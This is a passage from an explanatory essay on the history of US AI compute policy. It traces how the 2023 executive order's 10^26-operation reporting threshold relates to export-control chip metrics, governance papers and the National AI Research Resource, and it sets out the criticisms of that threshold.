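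Like the 2023 reporting rule, this procedure used a threshold number of operations to decide who had to notify the Commerce Department in advance. But it covered hardware exports and measured a machine's speed, whereas the 2023 order covered American companies' domestic work and measured the total computation used.

The old limits also went out of date quickly. As ordinary computers grew faster, officials repeatedly raised the 2,000 MTOPS limit, which reached 190,000 by 2002, and in 2006 they replaced the measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, warns that outdated definitions have made earlier technology rules useless or even counterproductive, and recommends letting regulators change compute thresholds quickly. Thresholds for training runs can become outdated through better software as well as faster chips. The article cites research estimating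 that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for the three years after the order, a developer in late 2026 could achieve with about 6 × 10^24 operations what took 10^26 in 2023.

The chip rules of October 2022 set a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. They set a second threshold of 4,800 for a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. NVIDIA's A100 just met both thresholds, since its links run at 600 gigabytes per second and it reaches 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chipmaker from changing a chip's rating by switching to shorter numbers.

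The order's rule for clusters has a similar form, combining a peak speed with a minimum speed for the network between the machines. The planners of the research resource had not used such a test to decide who had obligations. BIS excluded sparsity from its revised chip rules of October 2023 and from its proposed reporting rule of 2024, so it is reasonable to suppose that the methods for counting a cluster's speed came from export control.

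The reporting threshold for training runs resembles the chip rules less closely. President Biden counted every operation equally, without multiplying by bits, and the chip rules don't limit the total number of operations. The only apparent link is the figure Matheny gave in April in "bit operations". If he meant operations multiplied by bits, he was applying the chip rules' way of counting to a training run, and he dropped it two months later.

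People who worked on chip controls saw the controls as the start of something larger. According to Defense Daily, a witness at the April hearing called the October 2022 rules "appropriate first steps to create a governance system". The thresholds and the chip rules share a reporting bureau, a set of advocates and a concern with foreign rivals, none of which the thresholds share with the research resource.

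### The governance papers and the data behind them

Both policies appear in one paper published before the government had adopted either. In April 2020, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and a large group of co-authors, including Clark, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which examined how outsiders could check AI companies' claims about their own systems. It recommended that governments give academics much more computing power to test those claims. It also recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same.

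Brundage and his co-authors saw access and measurement as serving the same purpose. They wrote two months before the first bills for the task force and more than three years before the order, so later writers did not invent the connection. But the measurement they had in mind was voluntary, would have involved one or a few companies, and came with no threshold or duty to tell the government. Supporters of the research resource in Congress mostly cited competition and fairness, and the task force treated AI auditing as one of many fields that the resource's users might work in.

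By the summer of 2023 the debate had moved from checking companies' claims to regulating the companies. In July Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, registration and reporting to show regulators what companies were doing, and possibly licences. They suggested training compute as a simple first test of which models to cover, with 10^26 operations as an example. The co-authors included Shavit; Eric Horvitz, who had served on the national commission with Matheny; and Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department.

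The paper appeared two weeks after Matheny's June testimony, but a paper with that many authors takes months to write, so the number was probably circulating among them and at RAND at about the same time. Either group could have got it from the other, or both could have got it from unrecorded conversations. The list of authors supports both accounts of where the thresholds came from, because Anderljung and Shavit had responded to the task force and Wolf had run export controls.

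The number also depended on public data. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so setting a threshold above that model required an outside estimate or private information. Epoch AI had been collecting published details of models and estimating the missing figures with the two methods described earlier. Its trend data let people judge how soon a given threshold would start to matter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute for GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

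Epoch AI's database was also useful in the access debate, since researchers used such records to show that universities had stopped building the largest models. The same estimates could be evidence that academics had too little compute and a guide to where a threshold would fall. Like OpenAI's earlier counts, the database was a common source for both policies, which explains why the policies use the same unit although neither borrowed from the other.

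### Why 10^26

No federal drafter appears to have published a reason for choosing 10^26. The closest is Alstott's remark to the Senate that a model of that size would be "several times larger than any AI system made before". He was speaking as a witness, but RAND was advising the White House at about that time. BIS similarly noted in 2024 that virtually no model in use had reached the threshold.

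On this explanation, the number was set just above the largest models that existed in 2023. The law article describes some proposals that would put the threshold at the level of current models, as the European Union did with 10^25, which covers GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Others would put it above every model already deployed, at 10^26 or 10^27. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10^26 is the next power of ten. A threshold of 10^27 would have been fifty times the size of GPT-4, and companies might not have reached it for years.

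State Senator Scott Wiener, who used the same figure in his California bill, defended it by saying that it excluded models already known to be harmless. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, he wrote that existing models "have been tested for highly hazardous capabilities" and that the bill would not cover them. That is a reason to set the threshold above current models, but it doesn't show that danger begins there. Wiener also said that the metric could change later.

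Critics called the choice arbitrary. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, found "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a measure of risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought that people had proposed the metric "in good faith" before the order, but that it was already becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who supported the thresholds, accepted that they did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but said this was no reason to do nothing.

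Research on scaling gives a reason to use compute as a measure but no reason to prefer 10^26 to, say, 3 × 10^25, so it supports the critics on the narrow question of the number. Scaling laws describe smooth improvement with no special point along the way. Some abilities do seem to appear suddenly, but at different amounts of compute. The law article gives the example of arithmetic in versions of GPT-3, which jumped from almost nothing at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps are only a result of how people score the tests, in which case they wouldn't support a particular threshold either.

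Another argument for a high threshold involves the compute divide. The law article points out that training thresholds spare small companies, universities and individual researchers. Studies of academic compute had shown how far universities were from the largest training runs, so officials could be confident that a threshold near the frontier would hardly affect them. None of the three RAND testimonies makes this argument, and anyone could have reached the same conclusion from the price of a large training run. Still, this is the most direct way the evidence about access could have influenced the thresholds.

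The order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models is even harder to trace. Alstott spent much of his testimony on biological weapons, but his only numerical proposal on the subject was that companies making DNA to order should screen any piece longer than 50 base pairs. He did not suggest a separate limit on compute. The general reason for a separate limit is that some specialised models need little compute. The law article cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to find toxic molecules and that generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

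Heim and Anderljung had cited a similar case in arguing for their tiers. The case supports part of their argument, since the tool's developers had meant it for medicine. But it also shows the weakness of their measure, because a rule based on compute alone would have missed the tool. A much lower threshold for biology is one way to address that weakness, but it doesn't explain why the drafters chose 10^23 rather than another low number.

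### One theory for both policies

Four months after the order, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Heim, Anderljung, Brundage and others, brought access and thresholds into a single theory. It argued that governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to change who has the resources to do so, and to enforce rules. Reports on large training runs serve the first purpose. A research resource for universities serves the second, as do subsidies and export controls that shift compute towards some users and away from others.

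The theory is useful for comparing policies because it sorts them by what they do with the chips, but it doesn't show where they came from. Congress ordered planning for the research resource because universities were falling behind companies, and President Biden later required the reports because his advisers feared weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Without that history, a reader may take the research resource and the thresholds for stages of one project.

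Hindsight also affects which older documents people notice. Someone looking for early signs of the thresholds in the consultation on the research resource will find Anthropic's remarks on monitoring, Sheehan and his colleagues' compute accounting, and Heim and Anderljung's tiers, but these are three or four replies out of more than a hundred. Most of the others were about data, privacy, cost or who should have access to the machines, and a reader in 2022 would have had little reason to pick out the few that mentioned counting operations.

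The theory that the two policies were connected holds for Heim, Anderljung and Brundage, who had argued for both wider access and closer measurement before the order. But they were a small group of researchers, and neither the task force's plan nor RAND's testimony combines the two ideas. The order contains both policies, and its drafters could have included them for separate reasons, since it also covered immigration, consumer protection and many other subjects.

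The two policies have developed separately since President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The pilot has continued, while federal oversight of powerful models returned in a 2026 executive order with cybersecurity provisions for "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 order, but the oversight is voluntary and does not include licensing.
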